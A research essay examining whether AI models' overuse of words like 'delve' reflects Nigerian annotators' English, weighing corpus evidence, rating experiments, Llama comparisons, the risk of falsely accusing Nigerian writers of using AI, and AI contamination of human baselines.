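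The table also shows that measuring GPT-3.5 against Nigerian writing instead of US writing would lower its overuse ratio but leave it far above 1, unless Nigerian medical abstracts contain far more "delves" than other Nigerian writing does. Even if all five Nigerian pairs came from separate occurrences, the upper limit for a count of five is 11.67, or 29 per million words, and GPT-3.5's rate would still be seven times as high.

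Chooi reports finding no Nigerian and US corpora online with similar content. The International Corpus of English (ICE) comes close, with a US written part of about 400,000 words available under license. Comparing Nigerian writing with that part would remove much of the difference in genre. The comparison would be good for common words but almost useless for "delve", because at the US rate of 1.6 per million words, there would be a 53% chance of finding none in the US texts.

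### A corpus large enough for the question

The Corpus of Global Web-based English (GloWbE) is large enough to compare how often "delve" appears in different Englishes. *Expanding horizons in the study of World Englishes* (Davies and Fuchs, 2015) describes the corpus, which contains 1.9 billion words from 1.8 million web pages in 20 countries. The Nigerian part has 42.6 million words and the US part has 386.8 million. All of the text predates ChatGPT by years.

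The corpus's pages came from Google searches for hundreds of very common three-word phrases, such as "and from the", so that the results would be close to random. Each search was run twice for each country, once across the web and once across blogs only. Informal blogs make up about 60% of the corpus, and the rest includes newspapers, magazines and company websites. This split roughly copies the balance of ICE, which is about 60% speech.

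Davies and Fuchs needed a large corpus because in a million words of text, perhaps a few hundred words are frequent enough for comparing countries. In GloWbE, more than 100,000 words (counting all forms of a word together) occur over 100 times each. Davies and Fuchs show, for example, that "hand phone", meaning a mobile phone, is characteristic of Malaysia. GloWbE is about 100 times the size of ICE, according to *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, a page on the website that hosts GloWbE. The page's tests that needed words typical of one country used only words that occurred at least 60 times there, in at least 20 different texts.

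"Delve" should easily pass that threshold. GloWbE's Nigerian pages should contain about 266 occurrences if Nigerians use it 6.2 times per million words, and about 67 if they use it only as often as Americans. With 266 Nigerian and 607 US occurrences, the interval for a fourfold ratio would narrow from 1–16 to about 3.4–4.6.

GloWbE is free to search, but nobody seems to have published its "delve" rates by country. The search would take a few minutes, and we would learn much more from it than from the five word pairs.

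Davies and Fuchs relied on Google to decide which country a website belongs to. For addresses that don't end in a country code, Google used clues such as where the server is, who links to the site and who visits it. They checked hundreds of sites and found no errors. But a site's writers may come from another country. A Nigerian newspaper may print reports from a foreign news agency, and a Nigerian living in Houston may write for a US blog. Either would make Nigerian and US English look more alike than they are.

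Bloggers may also differ between countries. If bloggers in Nigeria were mainly university graduates, while Americans of every background kept blogs, a higher rate of "delve" in Nigerian blogs could reflect the writers' education.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate nationality, a researcher would need texts from the same genres, in the same proportions, by writers with similar education.

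The texts should also date from the same years. Language Log shows "delve" rising since the 1940s in a historical corpus of American English. ICE accepts texts produced any time after 1989, so the rate of "delve" could differ between two components from different decades even if people in both countries used the word equally often in any given year.

Education is the hardest of these to match, because English plays a different role in the two countries. Chooi cites research that describes formal English in Nigeria as a mark of learning, and notes that for most Nigerians it is a language of school rather than family. That makes a higher rate of "delve" plausible. It also means that the average Nigerian who writes in English may have had more formal training in it than the average American who does. Matching graduates with graduates would remove part of that difference. A researcher should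 do this to find out whether graduates write differently in Lagos and Chicago, but not to find out what Nigerian English is like.

Formality also varies within Nigeria. Chooi mentions a survey in which 87% of students at one Nigerian institution used contractions in their writing, although most of them also said contractions affected their fluency.

None of the existing counts isolates business English, the subject of Hern's claim. ICE and the US corpus mix many kinds of writing, and GloWbE is mostly blogs. A better test would use company reports, proposals and professional emails from each country, all from before ChatGPT. If the true rates were 6.2 and 1.6 per million, about 6.4 million words from each country would contain roughly 40 and 10 occurrences, enough to give an interval of 2 to 8 for the ratio between the rates.

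Nigerians probably use "delve" more often than Americans. The evidence so far is the replies to Graham, the formality of Nigerian English, and Chooi's ratio. We know almost nothing about how large the difference is, and there is no good evidence that Nigerian English is unusual among the world's Englishes.

### Whose English should count as normal

If "delve" is ordinary in Lagos and odd in San Francisco, somebody has to decide which of them a model's English should resemble.

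Graham's position has some merit, because someone emailing a reader to ask for money should consider what that reader finds natural. He wrote that using more complicated words than you need "isn't using a language better". Not every Nigerian disagreed, and TheCable reports that some people in the discussion preferred the simplicity of American English. A company whose customers are mostly American could apply Graham's reasoning to its assistant, treating American usage as the norm and a Nigerian level of "delve" as too much. This would be a product choice, much like a newspaper's house style, and wouldn't imply that Nigerians write badly.

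The objection to an American norm is that people rarely treat it as a house style. The novelist Elnathan John called Graham's remark "dangerous and colonial". He recalled that many Nigerians were flogged at school for speaking their own languages, and that people in the West still make them prove what they know. He said they had to learn English, and to speak it better than its owners, and now hear that nobody really uses the words they learned. On the linguistics, Chooi similarly writes that "There is no Standard English", only varieties with features of their own. Nigeria alone has tens of millions of English speakers, and an American norm would make an assistant's English less natural for the many who may use one.

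One rate of "delve" can't suit both groups of readers. An assistant could follow the variety of English its user writes in, as it already does for spelling when someone asks for British English, but then it would have no single human baseline.

Choosing a baseline is much easier when the question is who wrote a text. To decide whether a person or a model wrote an email, you need to know how often people like the sender use "delve", regardless of what the reader considers good English. An American baseline is therefore wrong for a Nigerian sender.

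Suppose a model wrote 5% of the 200-word emails in an investor's inbox, people wrote the rest, and the investor accuses everyone whose email contains "delve" of using a model. The table uses the lower human rates, 1.6 per million for Americans and 6.2 for Nigerians, and is based on the assumption that models use the word as often in emails as in Juzek and Ward's medical abstracts.

| People who write the human emails | Wrong accusations if the model is GPT-3.5 | Wrong accusations if the model is GPT-4o-mini |
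|---|---|---|
| Americans | 13% | 42% |
| Nigerians | 37% | 74% |

If the model is GPT-3.5, "delve" is evidence of AI writing even when the sender is Nigerian, though more than a third of accusations based on it would be wrong. If the model is GPT-4o-mini, which uses "delve" much less, about three quarters would be wrong. The exact figures depend on the invented 5% and on five word pairs, but regardless of them, a rule that an American investor finds reliable with American senders will fail more often with Nigerian ones. The investor may never find out, because senders who get no reply can't defend themselves.

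Students have more to lose than someone whose email an investor ignores, because their education is at stake. In a reply quoted by TheCable, one person wrote that foreign students already face suspicion of cheating for being clever, and that professors will now take "delve" and "unlock" as proof that a student used ChatGPT. The linguist Uju Anya compared Graham to US and UK professors who punish Africans for using English that the professors assume they can't know.

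Automatic detectors could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Chooi cites earlier work showing that detectors are biased against non-native writers, and suggests they may be especially likely to misclassify people whose English resembles the annotators'. Chooi did not test this, but proposes running detectors on human text from many varieties of English and comparing how often they mislabel it as machine-written. GloWbE would be suitable because all of its pages are older than ChatGPT, so attributing any of them to ChatGPT would be a mistake.

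## Whether annotators passed their English to the models

Even if Nigerians write "delve" four times as often as Americans, it doesn't follow that Nigerian annotators taught the word to ChatGPT. That explanation holds only if four claims are all true.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People from the country wrote or rated answers for the model | Partly documented for OpenAI in 2022, with few if any Nigerians; inferred for Meta |
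| Their English favors the word | Probable for Nigeria, but from a handful of occurrences |
| They put the word in their answers, or preferred answers that contained it | Not shown for "delve"; weak evidence for other words |
| Training turned the preference into a habit | Plausible, and consistent with comparisons of base models and assistants |

### Who rated OpenAI's answers

The best public record of who the annotators were is for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. The largest nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%), and two of the 19 identified as Black or of African descent. If this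 team gave the model its "delve", the word more likely came from Filipino or Bangladeshi English than from Nigerian English.

OpenAI's annotators have also changed over time. Those who worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project, were more likely to be White and American. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information for GPT-4 and later models. Juzek and Ward cite a report in *Time* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic, but people can flag harmful text without choosing between two well-written answers.

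Researchers limit what English annotators can reward. OpenAI selected its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better. The instructions for the final evaluations asked for clear language and discouraged long, rambling answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. Still, the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for personal taste.

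### How a slight preference could become a habit

Annotators could pass on a word by writing it in example answers, but this can't explain much of the overuse. The contractors' example answers for InstructGPT contain about 620,000 tokens, or a little under half a million words. If every contractor had been Nigerian and had used "delve" 6.2 times per million words, it would appear about three times in those answers. A larger set of examples wouldn't explain the overuse either, because a model that imitated them perfectly would still use "delve" 6.2 times per million words, while GPT-3.5 used it 209 times per million in medical abstracts.

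Choosing between answers can have a much larger effect. In the idealized mathematics behind both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, training changes the odds that a model writes one answer instead of another:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

The reward difference measures how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If they choose it with probability w, the difference is ln(w ÷ (1 − w)). β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model, and smaller values let it move further. Suppose raters choose answers with a certain style 52.4% of the time, a preference that nobody would notice from reading the ratings. The reward difference is ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6), or about 0.096. Training then makes the preferred style 2.6 times as likely relative to the alternative if β is 0.1, and about 120 times as likely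 if β is 0.02.

Real training only approximates this formula, and it must first detect the preference, which is feasible with enough ratings. OpenAI's contractors ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives at least 200,000 pairs. About 1,700 independent comparisons would be enough to distinguish 52.4% from 50%, though only pairs that differ in the relevant style count.

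InstructGPT probably picked up a habit of hedging this way. It sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about the model's knowledge. In that case the preference came from the employer's instructions. A habit that a model acquires from ratings may therefore be no evidence about the raters' own English.

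Besides comparing Llama Base with Instruct, Juzek and Ward tested the effect of post-training by measuring how well Llama 2's base and chat versions predicted the words in 10,000 human abstracts and in GPT-3.5's versions of them. Lower scores per word mean better prediction. The base model scored almost the same on both sets (1.616 and 1.633), while the chat model scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on GPT-3.5's. Post-training thus seems to have pushed Llama 2 towards the style of another company's assistant. Word choice may be only part of that style, and the scores don't show which part of post-training was responsible.

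### Did raters prefer the suspect words?

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments in which people chose between versions of a scientific abstract. The first, in 2024, had 201 participants in India. GPT-3.5 wrote one version of each abstract with at least three of the 21 overused words and another with none. Each participant saw five of these test pairs, mixed with pairs in which neither version contained the words. After exclusions, 607 ratings of the test pairs remained.

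Overall, the participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 test pairs, the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence. For these pairs, Juzek and Ward estimate that participants chose the other version about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). Participants showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

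So raters in India seem to have disliked "delve", the opposite of what the annotator explanation requires. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. The people who rated answers for GPT-3.5 worked before ChatGPT was released and could not have had that reaction, so the result doesn't tell us much about them. Juzek and Ward had not planned to analyze the "delve" pairs separately, and their method may also have produced bad abstracts. An abstract that has to include "surpasses" will probably be worse if the study doesn't report that anything exceeded anything else.

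In 2025 Juzek and Ward tried again with a better method. Llama 3.2-3B Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without being told which words to use. They scored each version by adding up, for every word in it, how much more often Instruct used that word than Base did. They chose 30 abstracts and paired a high-scoring version of each (average score 7.2) with a low-scoring one (average 1.7) of about the same length.

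They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, all in countries where English is official or widely used. Nearly half failed the attention or speed checks or completed too few items. The remaining participants' 4,039 ratings favored the high-scoring versions by 52.4% to 47.6% (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats every rating as independent, but all the ratings concern the same 30 pairs, and each participant rated up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for this. It estimates the preference at 0.524, with a z-score of 33.2, which they report as highly significant. But that z-score compares 0.524 with zero, the value if nobody ever chose the high-scoring version. If participants had no preference, the value would be 0.5. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from 0.493 to 0.555, which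 includes 0.5. The participants did lean towards the high-scoring versions of these 30 abstracts, but we can't be confident that they would do so with 30 others.

The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Perhaps they had learned to associate that word with AI too. Otherwise, raters like these would have discouraged the word that increased the most between Base and Instruct.

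The 2025 experiment doesn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or any of the other 20 well-known words. There is therefore no experimental evidence that annotators from any country prefer text with "delve".

### Dialect, age, hurry or a taste for formal prose

Neither experiment had a comparison group from the United States or Britain. If 400 Americans had read the same 30 pairs, they might also have chosen the high-scoring versions 52.4% of the time, in which case the preference would have nothing to do with African English. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the rating task explains the preference.

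Age is a reasonable candidate. The participants were about 30 on average, and three quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were under 35. Almost all the words that models overuse were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. If young people were leading that change, young raters in Ohio might favor the same words as young raters in Nairobi.

Hurry could have the same effect. An annotator comparing two passages about an unfamiliar subject may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, because noticing a word is quicker than checking an argument. Juzek and Ward believe that annotation companies often underpay their workers and put them under time pressure. Their own participants earned about $15 an hour, so the experiment probably understates this effect. Some of them may still have hurried, because Juzek and Ward allowed for skimming and kept ratings that took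 as little as 40% of the estimated minimum reading time.

Raters may also want an assistant to write more formally than they do. *DialectLLM* (2026) had native speakers of six varieties of English, including Nigerian and Indian, compare two versions of an answer in their own dialect, one resembling how a user might write and the other designed for an assistant. The speakers preferred the assistant version in 80.65% of cases and the user version in 4.23%. Their comments suggest that some everyday features of a dialect sound natural from a user but wrong from an assistant. A Nigerian annotator may therefore reward a word because it sounds proper for an assistant, whether or not people around them use it.

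A preference for formal prose is hard to separate from dialect, because many Nigerians write English formally. If Nigerian raters reward formal prose more than American raters do, they could teach the model a general formality that includes "delve". But if raters everywhere want assistants to be formal, hiring American raters would have produced the same model.

### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

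Chooi avoided having to recruit raters by comparing two generations of Meta's models. In March 2024, Scale AI cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from Remotasks, its annotation platform. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians had rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, their English might be visible only in Llama 2. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out only a month after the cutoff.

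For each generation, Chooi had the base model and the assistant answer the same two sets of test prompts. This produced between 220,000 and 260,000 pairs of neighboring words from each model. Chooi then compared how often each pair occurred in the model's text and in the Nigerian and US corpora, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let P and Q be the shares of each word pair in two texts, and let M be the average of P and Q for each pair. The distance is:

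distance = √(½ × sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M))

Each sum runs over all the word pairs, and a pair that is missing from a text adds nothing to that text's sum. The distance is 0 if the two texts use every pair equally often and 1 if they have no pairs in common. Suppose the only pairs were "it is" and "it's a". If one text used them 80:20 and another 20:80, M would be 50:50 and the distance would be 0.53. Real texts contain many rare pairs that appear in only one of the two texts being compared, so even the two human corpora are 0.66 apart.

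| Model | Distance to Nigerian corpus | Distance to US corpus | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 Base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The last column shows how much closer a model is to the Nigerian corpus than to the US one. Post-training raised this value by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a difference in differences of 0.0049. This removes anything the two generations share and any difference that already existed between their base models. The base models here have the same value, which strengthens the comparison.

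On this measure, Llama 2 Chat moved towards Nigerian English relative to US English, and Llama 3.1 Instruct moved away from it. Post-training took both assistants further from both human corpora. Llama 2 Chat's distance to the Nigerian corpus rose from 0.6913 to 0.6946, but it counts as moving towards Nigerian English because its distance to the US corpus rose by twice as much. Chooi gives no error margins. A bootstrap test on the answers would show whether 0.0049 is more than chance would produce.

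### Did Nigerians work on Llama 2?

Nobody has documented that annotators passed their English to the models. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI, and notes that Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* lists Meta among Scale AI's customers, but when the news agency AFP asked Meta about the relationship, it declined to comment. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) explains that the company set up Remotasks as a separate platform to protect its customers' confidentiality, so workers may not have known whose model they were rating.

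Even if Meta did use Remotasks, Nigerian workers on the platform may have done other kinds of work. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting, media labelling and AI training among the tasks available in Kenya. Gold, a technology reporter, mentions labelling data from lidar, the laser sensors on some cars, which would not affect a chatbot's English.

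The closure didn't stop everyone from working either. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) describes Remotasks shutting down thousands of accounts in African countries. But Kenyan workers told AlgorithmWatch that they carried on at Outlier, Remotasks's sister platform, through accounts registered in countries such as Canada and Italy. If Nigerians did the same, some of them could have worked on Llama 3.1. Meta could also have reused ratings it collected before March 2024.

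Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta may also have written new instructions for annotators, chosen different example answers or decided it wanted a friendlier assistant. The difference in differences can't remove the effects of these changes, because they would also have happened in post-training. With only one model from before the closure and one from after it, the test can't separate them from the effect of losing Nigerian annotators. The models also differ in size, since Chooi compared the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Chooi suggests repeating the test with the smaller Llama 2.

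### How genre could produce the same result

To explain the distances, Chooi looked for word pairs that were more common in one human corpus than in the other and whose frequency post-training had raised more in the corresponding Llama.

| Nigerian corpus and Llama 2 Chat | US corpus and Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|
| of the | do you |
| it is | it's a |
| in the | and a |
| and the | i was |
| should be | to a |
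| that the | and then |
| is not | it's not |
| can be | trying to |
| such as | like a |
| by the | more than |

The pairs in the left column are what you would expect from reports, essays and textbooks, where writers explain what "should be" done and give examples with "such as". The right column sounds like someone telling a story or chatting. None of the pairs in the left column is distinctively Nigerian, and a comparison of American textbooks with American novels would probably produce much the same columns.

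The US and Nigerian corpora contain different mixtures of genres. Even without speech and television, the US sample includes fiction and blogs, which have plenty of "i was" and "and then". Chooi acknowledges that this mismatch might explain the result better than a difference in style between the two countries would.

Suppose, for example, that Nigerians and Americans write identically, and both use "it is" and "it's a" in a ratio of 80:20 in essays and 20:80 in stories. The Nigerian corpus is all essays, so its ratio is 80:20. The US corpus is half essays and half stories, so its ratio is 50:50. A base model starts at 65:35, and post-training makes its writing more like an essay, at 75:25. Its distance to the Nigerian corpus falls from 0.14 to 0.05, and its distance to the US corpus rises from 0.13 to 0.22. The model appears to have moved towards Nigerian English, although the two countries'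 English is the same.

Something similar may have happened with the Llama models. When Chooi asked both for a travel blog post about Hawaii, Llama 2 Chat wrote a guide with a title, an introduction and a numbered list of cultural experiences. The Llama 3 assistant wrote a story that began with stepping off the plane into warm tropical air. One example proves little, but if the models often differed like this, Llama 2 Chat would use "such as" more often and Llama 3 would use "i was" more often, regardless of who had rated their answers.

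Genre also seems to matter. Both base models are closer to the Nigerian corpus than to the US one by 0.0149, before any annotator has rated their answers. This gap is more than four times the shift that Chooi attributes to Llama 2's post-training. Chooi describes base models' training text as predominantly US English, so dialect should have put them closer to the US corpus. They may be closer to the Nigerian corpus because its mixture of genres has more in common with answers to test questions.

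Chooi's strongest reply is that, after post-training, Llama 2 Chat used fewer contractions and Llama 3.1 Instruct used more. This is evidence against the idea that post-training makes every assistant more formal. It doesn't show that the raters' nationality made the difference, because a developer can ask for a more conversational tone without changing who rates the answers. The six recent models that Rudnicka and Juzek tested differed in their use of contractions by a factor of about 25.

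### "Delve" in the two Llamas

The list of word pairs could never have included "delve", because the scoring favors very common pairs. Chooi therefore separately counted the pairs containing "delve".

| Model | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 223,695 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 Base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 12 | 243,718 | 49 |

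If Nigerian annotators were the main source of "delve", Llama 3.1 Instruct, which came after the closure, should use it less than Llama 2 Chat. Instead, it used the word 1.6 times as often. Chance could easily have produced this increase. If both assistants had the same underlying rate, Llama 3.1 Instruct would have at least 12 of the 19 pairs 23% of the time. But a large decrease is hard to reconcile with these counts. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4, or from 0.4 to 6 if every "delve" produced two pairs.

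Chooi points out that post-training multiplied the rate by 8 in Llama 2 and by only 6 in Llama 3.1, which would fit the theory. Chooi sensibly draws no conclusion from these figures, which depend on one pair in Llama 2 Base and two in Llama 3.1 Base. One more pair in Llama 2 Base would have cut its multiple from 8 to 4.

The counts don't support the theory's only clear prediction about "delve", the word that started the argument. They also don't rule out an influence from Nigerian annotators, because Llama 3.1 might have learned the word from text that other models had written, which would have hidden the effect of the closure.

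### An experiment that would decide the matter

The rating experiment needs Nigerian and American raters of similar age and education, and preferably groups from Britain, India and the Philippines as well. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) is a precedent because groups in India and Nigeria judged the same items, though they compared stories rather than word choice. The two texts in each pair should differ only in one expression, such as "delve into" versus "look into". Half of the raters in each country should have a strict time limit. Some pairs should test formal words that models don't overuse.

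| Explanation | What the ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Dialect | Nigerians prefer "delve" more than Americans of the same age and education do, with or without a time limit |
| Age | Younger raters prefer it in every country |
| Hurry | Raters with a time limit prefer it in every country |
| Taste for formal prose | Raters who prefer "delve" also prefer the other formal words |

If one country's raters chose "delve" 52.4% of the time and another's 50%, a study would need about 6,800 independent ratings from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $15 an hour and a minute per rating, that would cost about $1,700 per country, or twice as much if half the ratings had to be thrown out, as in 2025. The ratings should cover hundreds of different texts so that the result doesn't depend on just 30.

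"Delve" is now a poor word to test, because many raters have heard that it is a sign of AI. A better test would include less notorious words that are common in formal Nigerian writing and rare in American writing. If Nigerian raters favored these words and American raters didn't, annotators' English could plausibly reach a model through their ratings.

Even if Nigerian and American annotators rated answers differently, that would not show that training passes the difference on to a model. To show that, a researcher would have to give every copy of one base model the same example answers, then train some copies on Nigerian ratings and others on American ratings of the same answers. Chooi proposes a similar experiment. Each country would need several copies, trained on ratings from different people, because a single copy might reflect one rater's habits. If only the copies trained on Nigerian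 ratings overused the test words, the annotators' English would be the cause.

An easier test could use existing text. Chooi notes that the Remotasks closure affected Kenya but not the Philippines, and that corpora of both countries' English are available. If annotators' English explains the difference between the Llamas, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. The two corpora follow the same design, so genre would be much less of a problem than in the comparison between Nigeria and the US. The test still couldn't establish who worked on Llama 2, which only Meta or Scale AI could confirm.

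## The date of the human text

Human text in the right genre and variety of English can still come from the wrong year. Text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 contains no chatbot output, but it misses any change in the language since then. Recent text reflects current usage, but models wrote some of it, and people may have picked up words from models. Both effects bring the word rates in recent text closer to the models' own.

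Juzek and Ward give the rates of their 21 words in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and from the first months of 2024. Here are five of them, with GPT-3.5's overuse ratio against each year:

| Word | PubMed 2020, per million | PubMed 2024, per million | Ratio to 2020 | Ratio to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 872 | 13 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 26 | 3.7 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 13 | 1.3 |
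| realm | 2.25 | 10.85 | 4.8 | 0.99 |
| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 2.4 | 0.50 |

Both columns of ratios use the same model text and the same genre. GPT-3.5 overused "underscore" relative to human text from 2020 and underused it relative to human text from 2024. The word occurred about 27 times in the model's text, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

### How model text shrinks the ratio

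Suppose people use "pivotal" 10 times per million words and a model uses it 100 times, for an overuse ratio of 10. A researcher collects recent text in the belief that people wrote all of it, but the model wrote 10% of the words. The baseline rate is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 per million, and the ratio falls to 5.3. If R is the true ratio and s is the model's share of the words in the baseline:

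measured ratio = R ÷ (1 + s × (R − 1))

| Model's share of the baseline | True ratio 2 | True ratio 10 | True ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The measured ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ s, where s is the share of the baseline that the model wrote, so it most understates the words and punctuation that the model overuses most. If the model wrote half of the baseline, a word it uses 100 times as often as people do would have only a slightly higher measured ratio than one it uses 10 times as often.

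The formula applies only if the model text in the baseline comes from a model with the same habits as the one under test. For example, it fails for "underscore" in PubMed abstracts if GPT-3.5 is the model under test. A mixture of 2020 abstracts and GPT-3.5's text could not contain the word more than 18.12 times per million, which is GPT-3.5's own rate, but the 2024 abstracts contain it 36.40 times. Some authors probably used other models. GPT-4o-mini, which came out slightly later, used "underscore" 1,365 times per million. If the other models used it at a similar rate, their text would need to make up only about 2% of the 2024 abstracts to explain the rise.

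In principle, a researcher could subtract the model's contribution:

human rate = (baseline rate − s × model's rate) ÷ (1 − s)

For "pivotal", this is (19 − 10) ÷ 0.9 = 10, as it should be. But the result is very sensitive to s. A guess of 5% would give a ratio of 6.8, and a guess of 15% would give 21. The PubMed rates also imply different values of s for different words. If GPT-3.5 had produced all of the increase since 2020, its share of the 2024 text would be 8% based on "delves", 24% based on "intricate" and 73% based on "underscores".

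### Estimating how many authors used a model

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the extent of model use without generating any model text. The idea comes from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

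They took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, dated 2010 to 2024, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then projected the 2024 share from 2021 and 2022:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" estimates the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain a word by extending the word's rise from 2021 to 2022 for two more years. If a word was declining, the paper uses its 2022 share. It leaves out 2023 because models might already have affected that year's abstracts. For example, a word in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 would have an expected share of 1.3% in 2024. If it actually appeared in 3%, the excess would be 1.7 percentage points.

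"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Kobak and colleagues found 454 words that exceeded their thresholds in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. Nearly all of the pandemic's excess words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, which a new research topic would not easily explain.

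Changes in journals' abstract templates could have produced false results. If a journal began adding a copyright line to its abstracts in 2024, the words in that line would look overused. Kobak and colleagues removed such material from 286,744 abstracts.

To estimate how many abstracts authors had processed with a model, the study counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. With 10 common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", the share was 13.4 percentage points higher than expected. With 291 rarer words, none on the first list, it was 13.6 points higher. The study averaged the two and concluded that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had gone through a model. This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the words, or edit one that would have contained one anyway.

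Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the abstracts that would have contained the words anyway. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of open-access papers, contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but a model can add "these" only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise lack it. The minimum is therefore:

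(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25%

They repeated this with sets of words and took the highest result that wasn't too uncertain. They estimated that authors used a model on 31% of abstracts in 2024, 53% of abstracts in 2025, and 89% of full papers in December 2025.

These percentages can't serve as s in the formula for the ratio, because they include papers in which a model changed a few sentences. The share of words that models wrote must be lower. Contamination also varies by section. In random 255-word extracts from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections but 32% for Methods sections.

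A deeper problem with using these estimates to clean a baseline is that both assume people's own usage would have followed the old trend, so they can't show whether it has changed. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether "delves" was written by a model or by a person who picked the word up from one, though they expect such borrowing to be much rarer and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some writers now deliberately avoid the words, and that the projection becomes less reliable with each year after 2022.

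### Em dashes over time

Czuma's two studies track em dashes year by year. One covers the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints on medRxiv, and the other covers 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices.

| Year | medRxiv Discussion sections with an em dash | Unspaced em dashes per 1,000 characters of press release |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% | not measured |
| 2021 | 4.6% | 0.100 |
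| 2022 | 4.0% | 0.104 |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 0.116 |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 0.217 |

Over the full periods, the medRxiv share rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% after it, and the congressional rate rose from 0.102 in 2021–2022 to 0.158 in 2023–2025. Em dashes with spaces around them also roughly doubled in the press releases. Counting em dashes with and without spaces, the rate in the releases rose from about 0.8 per thousand words in 2021 to about 1.9 in 2025. Using the 2025 releases as the baseline instead of the 2021 releases would lower GPT-4.1's overuse ratio from about 13 to less than 6.

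The em dash rose later than "underscore" and other words that models favor, which had already begun to rise in the press releases in 2023 and 2024. Czuma suggests that institutions adopted models gradually as the models improved, but that should have delayed the words too. Perhaps the models that people used at first wrote fewer em dashes. Text from 2023 may still be a usable human baseline for em dashes, even though it is too late for "delves".

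A rise in em dashes could also come from software that inserts or preserves them. Czuma checked for this in medRxiv by looking at sections that authors rarely polish. Em dashes remained almost absent from Data Availability statements, but in Acknowledgments they rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. Czuma emphasizes that this increase is tiny in percentage points, but the figure also doubled, so the check is only partly reassuring.

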